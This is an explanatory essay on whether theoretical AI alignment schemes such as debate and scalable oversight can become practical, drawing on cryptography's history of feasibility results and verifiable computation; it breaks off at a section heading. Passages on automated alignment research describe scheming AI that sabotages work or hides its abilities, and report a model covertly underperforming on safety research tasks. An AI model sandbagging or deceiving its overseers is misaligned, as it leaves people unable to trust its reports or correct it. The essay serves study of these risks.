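# Do impractical theoretical results in AI alignment become usable tools? The evidence from cryptography

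## What a feasibility result proves and what it leaves out

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult because developers shape a modern model's behaviour through training that rewards some outputs over others, instead of writing it down rule by rule. The resulting model may have learned what its trainers wanted, or only something that happened to score well. Developers mostly work on this problem empirically, by trying a method, measuring the result and adjusting. A smaller body of work starts from mathematics. A theoretical alignment scheme is a proposal for making AI act as intended that rests on a theorem or a formal model, and that no developer yet uses on leading models.

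Scalable oversight is the part of alignment that studies how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable AI. Human ratings work as a training signal as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that condition is starting to fail. In October 2026, an internal model at the AI company Anthropic found the central algorithm in the company's paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with no human input. The website that hosts the paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". People can still trust the result because a version of the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No such checker exists for medical advice or business plans. Several proposals aim to help the weaker judge in these cases, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers have proved theorems about some of these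 proposals.

Those theorems resemble feasibility results, which are common in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting communication and computation from spying and tampering. A feasibility result proves that a task is possible in principle, usually in polynomial time, but not that it is practical. *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how. It says that existing obfuscators "should primarily be viewed as feasibility results" and would have to run several orders of magnitude faster before anyone could deploy them. Other feasibility results in cryptography became ordinary products, and whether the alignment theorems will do the same depends partly on what such a proof leaves out.

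### Polynomial time and the price of a real run

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size $n$ is at most a constant times a fixed power of $n$, such as $5n^2$ or $10^{30}n^3$. An exponential algorithm takes something like $2^n$ steps, so each extra unit of input doubles the work. Theorists usually compare algorithms by asymptotic cost, which is how the work grows with the input size, ignoring constant factors. They ignore constants because these vary with the machine and the programmer, while the growth rate does not. Concrete cost is the actual time, memory and money that an input of realistic size requires.

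The two measures can rank two algorithms in opposite orders. Suppose one algorithm needs $10^{30}n^3$ steps and another needs $2^n$, and both run on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Input size $n$ | Polynomial method | Exponential method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 million years | under a trillionth of a second |
| 50 | 4 billion years | a thousandth of a second |
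| 80 | 16 billion years | 14 days |
| 100 | 32 billion years | 40,000 years |
| 121 | 56 billion years | 84 billion years |

The polynomial method only becomes faster at $n = 121$, where either method would take several times the present age of the universe to run. A theorist would still be right to call the polynomial method efficient and the other inefficient, but the other is the better choice for any input someone could actually run.

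Some real numbers are far more extreme than these invented ones. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is built from three true-or-false variables or their negations. Anthropic's algorithm solves it in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated where it becomes faster than the best earlier methods. For the counting version of the problem, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, that point was at about $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around $2^{266}$). OpenAI published its own algorithm in the same month. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated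 that this algorithm tries every assignment on any input that fits in any computer's memory.

Majdoddin also found that better engineering could not close the gap for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. Whatever the constants, none of these algorithms gains on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. So an impractical proof may need only some years of optimisation to become usable, or it may need a different idea, and the asymptotic bound doesn't show which.

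### Matrix multiplication

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, so a faster method would be widely useful. The textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices uses $n$ multiplications for each of the $n^2$ entries in the answer, or $n^3$ in total. For two-by-two matrices, that is eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that eight was the minimum and instead found a method that uses seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021).

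The saving compounds because the method is recursive. It splits each large matrix into four blocks, multiplies the blocks as if they were single numbers, using seven block products instead of eight, and then computes each block product the same way. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, so the method needs $7^{10}$ multiplications, about 282 million, while the textbook method needs $8^{10}$, about 1.07 billion. In general, the count grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or roughly $n^{2.81}$. However, the method needs extra additions and a more awkward pattern of memory access.

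Theorists then spent half a century lowering the exponent. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) recounts how refinements of a 1990 identity by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd eventually brought it just below 2.3712. Nobody uses these methods in practice, because their constants are too large. *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) uses Ken Regan's term "galactic algorithm" for a method that has superb asymptotic behaviour but is never used to compute anything.

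Lipton also put Strassen's original method on the list, and readers objected. Michael Mitzenmacher, who had set it as a programming exercise, reported that it overtook the textbook method on matrices with only tens of rows. Others replied that textbook code carefully tuned to a processor's memory and parallel instructions stays ahead until a thousand rows or more. Both sides were probably right about the code they had in mind, and programmers do use Strassen's method today. Researchers are still developing methods with similarly modest gains. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a scheme for four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.79, but leaves measuring its practical benefit to future experiments.

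In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. Pass turned the proof into an explicit algorithm, which it called "galactic". In November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For matrices with 10,000 rows, $n^3$ is a trillion and $n^{9/4}$ is a billion, but that thousandfold saving is only theoretical, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. The part of the theory that programmers use has changed little in the 57 years since Strassen.

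Lipton saw value in galactic algorithms. Some contain techniques that people reuse in practical methods, some improve until they are usable, and some disprove a conjecture that something is impossible. One reader nominated Craig Gentry's homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Lipton replied in the comment thread that cryptography had "a good history of converting galactic ones" into usable algorithms, but he didn't support this with a count.

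### Provers, verifiers and what they rely on

Many cryptographic protocols have the same two roles as scalable oversight. The prover is the powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim, and the verifier is the weaker party that checks it. For example, a dinner guest who insists that two brands of cola taste different is a prover. The host, who cannot taste any difference, is the verifier and can test the claim by pouring the glasses out of sight and asking the guest which is which. A protocol in which the verifier checks a claim by questioning the prover is called an interactive proof.

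Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability. A bluffing guest guesses right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence, but the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness with the same numbers, allowing an error of at most 1/2 in one run, which $k$ runs reduce to $2^{-k}$. The definition covers every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power. This attracts alignment researchers because, with the AI as prover and a person as verifier, a sound protocol would protect the person without assuming that the AI is honest or that its abilities are limited.

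An oracle is a function that a protocol can query but not inspect. A tourist who asks a local whether a phrase is polite can use the answer without knowing how the local decided. Alignment theory often treats human judgment as an oracle, so whether a scheme is practical depends on how much of people's time it needs as well as how much computation. A scheme that needs $n^2$ judgments for a task of $n$ steps has a polynomial bound, but at 10,000 steps it needs 100 million judgments. At a minute each, they would take one full-time worker about 800 years.

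The last of these terms is the hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some problem has no efficient solution. A protocol's security depends on it. The owner of a bicycle with a combination lock makes a hardness assumption by supposing that a thief can do no better than try every combination. As Barak and colleagues explain, most of cryptography needs problems that are hard to compute, but most of the problems in use have not been proved hard. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm refuted one well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

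Another was weakened a month later, when Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported that an AI had found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards rely on the hardness of those problems to withstand quantum computers. The attack is impractical. Aaronson noted its large constant factors from the start, and a later update, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, adds that the computation required also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, a measure of its dimension. Here the gap between asymptotic and concrete efficiency benefits the people whose data the encryption protects.

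### Five milestones and the deployment lag

Five dates make it possible to compare how different results fared:

1. someone poses the problem;
2. someone proves that a solution is feasible;
3. someone builds the first implementation;
4. someone first relies on it for a purpose other than showing that it works, which counts as first real use;
5. use becomes routine.

The deployment lag is the number of years from the feasibility proof to the first real use.

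Measuring from when a problem was posed, rather than from when it was first solved in theory, can add decades to the wait. Cryptographers posed the problem of homomorphic encryption in 1978 and Gentry solved it in 2009, a difference of 31 years. The wait from proof to use is the relevant precedent for a scheme that already has its theorem, but it is too optimistic for an alignment problem that nobody has solved even in principle, because it omits the search for a proof and excludes every problem for which none was found. The longer measure, however, includes years in which hardly anyone was working on the problem.

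Even the date of a feasibility proof can be uncertain. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. Barak and colleagues date the definition and the first examples to 1982, but the paper took three years to be accepted, and the examples covered only a few special problems. Another team later extended the idea to every statement that has an efficiently checkable proof. A historian could defend dating the feasibility proof to the 1982 work, the paper's acceptance, or the later extension.

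Some results also have no end date. If the Coppersmith–Winograd method counts as a feasibility result, its lag is at least 36 years and still growing. Statisticians call such a case censored because only the minimum lag is known. Leaving censored cases out of an average would make theory seem to become useful faster than it does.

### What counts as a deployable alignment tool

For alignment, "first real use" needs a stricter meaning, because researchers can demonstrate almost anything on a small enough model. A deployable alignment tool is a method that a developer uses in training a leading model or in deciding whether to release it. The computing and staff time it requires, and any loss in the model's usefulness, must be small enough that the developer keeps using the method under an ordinary release schedule.

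A laboratory demonstration does not meet that standard. Suppose a research group trains two small models to debate reading-comprehension questions and finds that judges who watch the debates answer more accurately. The group has reached the third milestone, a first implementation, but its result has not changed any model the public uses or affected any decision to release one. The method would meet the standard if a developer delayed a leading model because the same procedure had exposed a fault in it, and kept the procedure for the next model.

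Engineers often make a resource-intensive method practical by dropping one of the conditions of the original theorem, for instance by replacing the human judge with a trained model that imitates one. The modified method may work well, but the evidence for it is then experimental, and the soundness guarantee that made the original scheme attractive may no longer hold.

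## Four views on whether alignment theory will become practical in time

Alignment researchers disagree about whether any theoretical scheme will meet that standard while it still matters. Some want a solution in principle before anyone worries about making it practical. Others would rather improve existing systems. A more pessimistic group accepts that theory can become practical but thinks this happens too slowly. Still others, many of them at AI companies, expect AI systems to do much of the remaining research. Many researchers hold parts of several of these views.

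### Solve the problem in principle, then make it affordable

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring cabinet that seemed to play chess by clockwork. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He thought gears could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, but that only a mind could choose a chess move because the previous move doesn't dictate it.

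In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a machine that would play chess perfectly. It would list every legal continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, and then work backwards. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. This is possible in principle because a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move ends in a draw, so no game goes on forever. Nobody could run the program, since by Shannon's estimate there are around $10^{120}$ possible games. But Shannon could say exactly what a chess player has to compute, which Poe could not do before Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had worked out what computation is.

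The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment, turned this into a method called unbounded analysis. Researchers first look for a program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer, and then for one that runs on a real machine. They reason that a design can fail because the computer is too slow or because the designer doesn't know what to compute. Imagining unlimited computing power removes the first cause, so anyone who still can't describe a solution is confused about the problem itself, and better engineering won't help. Supporters of the method think alignment is at Poe's stage, because nobody can write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer.

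Their example of how a complete description helps is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that lead to the highest expected reward. Because the definition leaves nothing out, critics could say precisely what was wrong with it. AIXI maximises a reward signal, whether or not that signal reflects what anyone wants. The definition also places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that its own actions could damage or alter. Nobody has a solution for an agent that is part of its world, even assuming unlimited computing power.

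Work on self-modification illustrates the next steps of this method. Suppose an AI designs its own successor and should make sure that the successor keeps its goals. If the AI checked the successor by simulating it exactly, the AI would have to be the larger program, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Researchers therefore required that the AI be able to approve a successor from general facts about its design, without predicting each action. Even when they assumed the AI had unlimited time to search for logical proofs about the successor, they still didn't know how to build such an AI, and the problem remained theoretical for about nine years.

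Supporters acknowledge that this approach can go wrong. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test would expose may survive. A researcher can also hide the hard part inside an undefined symbol, like a chess theorist who tells the machine to choose the move with the greatest "goodness" but never says how to calculate it. This second risk applies to theorems that treat human judgment as an oracle, because they solve the whole problem only if real people can give the answers they assume.

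They also concede that a solution in principle may come long before a useful one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. That took several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, in which the program abandons a line of play once it can prove the line is no better than one already examined.

The 47 years may overstate the delay, because beating the world champion is a demanding end point and programs were playing weak but complete games before the end of the 1950s. In another respect the example is too optimistic, because Shannon's perfect method remained impractical. Deep Blue searched part of the tree and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped. Shannon had proposed this compromise in the same paper, but it gave up the guarantee of perfect play. This did little harm in chess, where a bad estimate can lose a game but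 the programmers can try again. Losing the guarantee could matter far more in alignment.

### Start from the systems that exist

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks published in 2022, argues for starting from existing machine learning as a complement to theory. They argued that machine learning was advancing quickly, and that a field that has not yet agreed on its problems and methods cannot absorb many new researchers. Machine learning, by contrast, already had a large community with a record of solving technical problems. Once someone defines a measure of progress, hundreds of teams can work on improving it at the same time.

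Their main objection was to reasoning about AI in the limit. Anyone who assumes an infinitely capable adversary will reject nearly every safeguard, since such an adversary could defeat it. Real attackers and defenders both improve, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. Researchers who assume a superintelligence also get no feedback. They don't know what kind of system it will be, have nothing to test, and may work for years without learning whether they are making progress.

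Woodside and Hendrycks drew support from computer security. People who defend real networks make attacks harder and add several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. They do not look for a design that makes every failure impossible. Even RSA, the encryption method that long protected much of the internet, rests on the assumption that nobody can efficiently factor very large numbers. On this view, reducing the chance of a failure from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand is real progress.

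They also had an example of an impractical method becoming practical without any theorem. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, compare every item in their input with every other item, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. An early image model called iGPT treated each pixel as one item, which took an extreme amount of computation, and researchers spent more than a year trying to reduce it. A team at Google Brain then succeeded with a simple idea, which they tested on real images. They cut each image into square patches and treated each patch as one item. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16, so the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 65,000.

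A reader of the series questioned the lesson from security, pointing out that cryptography had produced many of its most useful inventions by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. A coauthor agreed but doubted that alignment could do the same, for two reasons. The first was that encryption is only part of keeping information safe, because a perfect cipher is useless if someone steals the key. The second was that theory helps less with deep learning than with cryptography.

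The reader accepted both points but still wanted to know how much worse off security would be without its theorists. The question came from a resemblance between cryptography and work on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The aim is to make a model truthfully report what it knows when no person can check the answer. Researchers propose a training method, try to invent a case in which a model trained that way would deceive its overseers, then repair the method and repeat the process. Cryptographers work on proposed ciphers in much the same way.

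The resemblance is real but limited to how people argue. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can usually demonstrate the break on a computer, whereas someone who describes a hypothetical deceptive model has to persuade colleagues that training could produce one. However, Woodside and Hendrycks's preference for measurable progress works best where people can recognise a failure, and eliciting latent knowledge is a problem because sometimes they can't.

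### The path exists but takes too long

The most direct use of cryptography against optimism about alignment came from a critic who knew and admired cryptography. In a forum reply to a more hopeful alignment researcher, the critic allowed that some ideas seem hopeless at first and become workable after great effort. The critic's example was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. But even there, the critic wrote, people took decades to refine "security" into a definition such as "indistinguishability under adaptive chosen ciphertext attack", and then to find algorithms that satisfied it.

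The phrase describes a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, and a defender encrypts one of them and hands over the result, called the ciphertext. The attacker must guess which message it contains. Before guessing, the attacker may ask the defender to decrypt any other ciphertexts, including ones designed after seeing the defender's ciphertext. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly more often than chance allows.

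Real systems do give attackers this kind of help, though the assumption may seem far too generous. *Wonk post* (2018) explains that a server that reveals only whether a ciphertext decrypted correctly gives away one bit of information, and an attacker may be able to build on that to recover the whole message. Some schemes fail under even weaker attacks. In the textbook case, Michael Rabin's encryption scheme, one well-chosen decryption can reveal the secret key.

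For example, suppose the public key is 77 and the secret is its prime factors, 7 and 11. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. An attacker picks the number 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and asks for the decryption of 23. The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 all have squares that leave this remainder, so the answer could be any of them. If it is 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77 and so reveals the secret. The answer 32 works too, because 22 shares the factor 11 with 77. The answers 10 and 67 reveal nothing, so each attempt succeeds about half the time.

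Rabin correctly proved that reading messages without the key is as hard as factoring, but the proof did not cover an attacker who could obtain decryptions. The algebra used in the proof also lets such an attacker break the scheme. For alignment, this is perhaps a more worrying precedent than slowness, because a theorem protects people only against the failures its definitions include.

The definitions took about 15 years, from the mid-1970s to 1991, so "decades" overstates the time spent on them. In *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, Shoup calls the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when cryptographers invented the first public-key schemes, "the wild years", and the years that followed "the rigorous years". Shoup dates the first modern definition of secrecy to 1984, a version that allows decryptions before the attacker sees the target to 1990, and the full adaptive version to 1991. "Decades"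 is fairer if the count includes finding a good algorithm, because Ronald Cramer and Shoup published the first efficient scheme with a proof of adaptive security under standard assumptions in 1998.

The critic also claimed that the earliest public-key algorithms in use were all broken, though later ones built on them. This is true of the original versions but doesn't mean the work was wasted. Textbook RSA, for example, fails the adaptive definition, and engineers repaired it by adding random padding to each message before encrypting it.

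Cryptographers can define their concepts, prove theorems about them and run algorithms to find mistakes. If the corresponding steps are many times harder in alignment, researchers might find a correct idea and still be unable to tell it from similar but flawed ones. A nearly correct idea could then do harm by making people feel safe enough to build more powerful systems or neglect other precautions. This is a serious objection to hoping for partial success, and it applies to experimental methods as well as theoretical ones.

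Another reason to doubt that alignment theory will become practical in time is the amount of computing it can require. With present methods, training an AI entirely under encryption, and decrypting it only if it passes safety tests, would take somewhere between a thousand and a million times as much computing as ordinary training, which is more than any developer is likely to pay for.

Some people who worry about time go further and think proofs are a poor use of effort. They point out that deep learning has advanced almost entirely through experiment, often by tricks nobody could justify in advance, and they expect alignment to advance the same way. They have been sceptical, for example, of Christiano's work on "heuristic arguments", an attempt to explain a network's behaviour with something like a proof. In 2023, a common estimate was that 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety,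 compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning as a whole. Some sceptics thought that slow progress by so few people was little evidence of how hard the problem was, and that a much larger experimental effort could solve it.

Christiano has worked on theory for years, but he too is worried about time and evidently doubts that the theory will be ready. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Christiano appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026 to warn about how quickly AI may advance.

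### AI systems will do the work

The pessimistic argument assumes that people will do the research at the speed they always have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned that assumption in two essays. The earlier one, *AI for AI safety*, calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for making AI safe. Carlsmith meant automating the whole process of generating ideas, criticising them, running experiments and interpreting the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, from April 2025, examines whether this is possible. A talk at Anthropic the same month, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, calls this "the key question for solving alignment".

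Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such an AI might be much easier to build and trust than a superintelligence, and many copies of it could work on the remaining problems. But it is hard to know whether their work is good. People can judge the output directly, perhaps with help from other AI systems, or they can study the AI's general behavior to decide whether to trust the process that produced the output. Both are harder if the AI is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, because it might sabotage its work or pretend to be less able than it is.

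For this reason Carlsmith would automate experimental research first. Experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments, and some could improve the methods for supervising AI, which would make it safer to automate the conceptual work later. The plan is awkward because people need some scalable oversight before they can rely on automated researchers, and scalable oversight is one of the problems those researchers are supposed to solve.

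AI companies have made similar plans. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that models able to automate much of AI research were plausibly a couple of years away, and that the same models would take on the first important alignment projects done without close human direction. Carlsmith had joined the company by December of that year (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*). In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) described automation as increasingly important for safety research to keep pace with AI that helps build its successors.

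The evidence for that statement comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known faults to correct, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, measured the result on public tests and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's general ability. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

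Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same tests, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Eight hours is a short time to invent a training method, so the comparison doesn't show how the agents would do against a team with several months. It does show that this kind of work no longer depends on scarce specialists, as it did until recently.

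It is less clear what this means for theory. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, and contrasted them with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where no such test settles whether a solution works. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calling experimental research the most natural fit for current AI and grouping theoretical work with judgments about what researchers should aim for and how to measure it. That group also includes designing tests, although experimenters do this every day. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study improved scores on tests that people had already designed.

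Formal proofs are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify them, however strange their author's reasoning. Lean did this for the 3-SAT algorithm that an AI found on its own. AI could therefore make a known scheme more efficient, or extend its theorem, without anyone having to trust the AI. But verifying a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem's assumptions describe a real model and a real human judge, and Rabin's scheme shows how much can depend on that.

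The most developed criticism of the plan concerns errors of this kind. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if developers have confirmed that their AI researchers are not scheming. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and mistakes pass unnoticed when the people judging the work share a blind spot. Developers could then trust a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment and release a misaligned superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, helped invent debate, so he is not hostile to the project.

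A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong worries that making AI more capable may be easier to automate than making it safe. Developers can judge research that makes AI more capable by fairly objective measures, such as revenue, and can recover from a failed attempt. Alignment research depends on fallible human judgment, and some of its failures may be permanent. If capability research is easier to automate, AI labour would produce usable theory sooner but also bring forward the date by which people need it.

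So far, most automation is modest. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes four levels of automation set out by Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At the first level, people design the overall procedure and AI carries out parts of it. Transformer places current uses at this level, including systems that monitor other models' reasoning and agents that audit new models before release. Carlsmith's worry about AI systems that hide their abilities when doing research also has a recent example. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194* in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

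### Four questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement comes down to matters that evidence can address.

- **How often did impractical results in cryptography become usable, and how fast?** Chess and the definition of secure encryption are single examples, and a different choice could make theory look faster or slower.
- **How far have alignment schemes come?** A scheme with a theorem and a working prototype may need only to become cheaper. A problem such as safe self-modification, which researchers could not solve even with unlimited computing power, still needs its first proof.
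- **Are the two fields alike in the ways that matter?** Cryptographers eventually defined secrecy well enough to prove that a scheme provides it. If nobody can do the same for honesty or good intentions, even a complete record of cryptography's successes would be a poor guide, and Woodside and Hendrycks's case for working on existing systems becomes stronger.
- **How much time is left?** A wait of 15 years could be acceptable or disastrous depending on when AI systems become too capable for people to supervise, and on whether AI speeds up alignment theory more than it speeds up the arrival of those systems.

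## Proofs that a computation was done correctly

The first case from cryptography has almost the same aim as scalable oversight, which is to let a weak party check the work of a strong one. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy imagined a single reliable PC supervising supercomputers running untrusted software. By 2015, when Walfish and Blumberg surveyed the field in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, the problem had become common because ordinary companies ran their programs on rented machines they could not inspect.

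The usual precautions rely on assumptions about how those machines fail. Running a job on several of them catches an error only if they don't all share the same fault, and rechecking a small sample of answers works only if errors are common. A proof supplied with the answer would need few such assumptions, but it would be useful only if checking it took less computation than redoing the work. Theorists showed in 1992 that such proofs were possible. The first product to rely on them appeared in 2016, and most of the ideas that made them practical date from the nine years before that.

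### Zero-knowledge proofs and the PCP theorem

A traditional proof is a fixed text. In a 1985 paper, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described proofs in which the verifier tosses coins and asks questions. They also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which Barak and colleagues illustrate with the number 1,013,883,390,263,903. Someone who knows its two prime factors can show that one of them ends in 7 by publishing both, but a zero-knowledge proof establishes the same fact without revealing either factor.

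Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method that works for every statement with an efficiently checkable proof. It uses a puzzle about a network of dots and lines, in which the aim is to colour the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Any such statement translates into a puzzle of this kind, so it is enough to prove knowledge of a colouring:

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, colours the dots and covers each one.
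2. The verifier picks a line.
3. The prover uncovers the two dots at its ends, and the verifier checks that they differ.
4. They start again with a fresh swap.

The verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have written down without any help. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier could have simulated the whole conversation alone, because it then learns nothing from the prover. A prover without a valid colouring has to leave at least one line with the same colour at both ends. On a network of 1,000 lines, each round has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the prover, so its chance of escaping detection through 20,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. That is a lot of rounds for a small puzzle, and a statement about a real program would translate into a much larger puzzle.

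Zero knowledge hides the reason for a claim but doesn't reduce the work of checking it. To do that, theorists needed a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), which is written so redundantly that a reader can test it by sampling. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, guarantees that every efficiently checkable proof can be rewritten in this form, and that the number of bits sampled doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof. With later refinements, three randomly chosen bits are enough to give a fixed chance of catching a false proof, and repeating the test increases that chance.

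In the same year, Joe Kilian used PCPs to build a succinct argument, which is a short proof that a computation was done correctly. The proof is secure against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers use the name SNARKs for modern versions that need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

### How the check works

For example, a program might start from 3 and square the number three times modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17 each time. The square of 9 is 81, which becomes 13. Under this arithmetic, the numbers from 0 to 16 form a finite field, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division follow the usual rules. The prover claims that the final answer is 16.

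Both sides first turn the program into a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of simple operations, here three squarings in a row. Real programs give much larger circuits, because a circuit has no loops and must include the logic for every branch of every "if". (Nobody can write such a circuit for a human judgment, so interactive proofs for oversight need different methods.)

The prover then runs the circuit and records every value: 3, $a = 9$, $b = 13$, and the claimed output $y = 16$. This record would itself be a proof, but reading all of it would take the verifier as long as running the program.

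So the next step encodes the record in a way that makes one error visible almost everywhere. Each squaring has an error, which is the recorded result minus the correct one. The three errors become the coefficients of a polynomial:

$$Q(t) = (a-9)\,t + (b-a^2)\,t^2 + (y-b^2)\,t^3$$

If the record is correct, all three coefficients are zero, so $Q(t)$ is zero for every $t$. If a dishonest prover instead records 3, 9, 13, 15, two of the three squarings are still right, so a verifier who checked one at random would usually miss the mistake. But $Q(t)$ is now $-t^3$, which is zero at $t=0$ and nonzero at the other 16 values.

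A more careful liar can do slightly better. The record 3, 11, 16, 2 gives $Q(t) = t^3 + 14t^2 + 2t$, which is zero at 0, 1 and 2. No false record can have more zeros, because a cubic polynomial has at most three roots, so checking at a random $t$ detects any false record with a probability of at least 14/17. Detection is much more likely in a larger field: with a million operations and a field of $2^{128}$ numbers, a false record goes undetected with a probability below $10^{-32}$.

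The verifier now picks a random value, say $t = 3$. Sorting the terms modulo 17 gives

$$Q(3) \equiv (10y - 27) + (3a + 9b) + (8a^2 + 7b^2) \pmod{17}$$

The verifier can work out the first bracket alone, and asks the prover for the other two.

| Record | Verifier's own part | First answer | Second answer | Total modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 13, 16 (correct) | 14 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 3, 11, 16, 2 (false) | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

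The correct record passes and the false one fails. The verifier needs only two answers, however long the record is. It also asks a few extra questions to confirm that the prover computes all its answers from the same record.

A prover that knew in advance that $t$ would be 3 could still cheat by claiming the false output 2 and answering 7 and 0, which brings the total to 17, which counts as zero. The prover must therefore commit to its answers before the verifier reveals $t$. In Kilian's approach, the prover writes out the whole encoded proof, which in this example is a table of answers to every possible question. It then sends a fingerprint of the table, made with a hash function. Hash functions condense any file into a short fingerprint, and for a good one nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. When the questions arrive, the prover reveals the relevant entries, along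 with enough other fingerprints to link them to the original one.

### Tables larger than the universe

Writing out the answers takes the most work. In the example with two unknown values, the first table has $17^2 = 289$ entries, one for each way of weighting $a$ and $b$. The second covers the products $a^2$, $ab$, $ba$ and $b^2$, and has $17^4 = 83{,}521$ entries. A program with ten intermediate values has a hundred products, so its second table has $17^{100}$ entries, about $10^{123}$, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

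The full PCP theorem shortens the proof to polynomial length, but its constructions were so complicated that the constants were far too large for practical use. Walfish and Blumberg wrote that generating and checking these proofs would have taken thousands of years and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. Interactive proofs without PCPs were also impractical, because they required exponential time from an honest prover and did not appear to save the verifier any work.

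### What removed the cost

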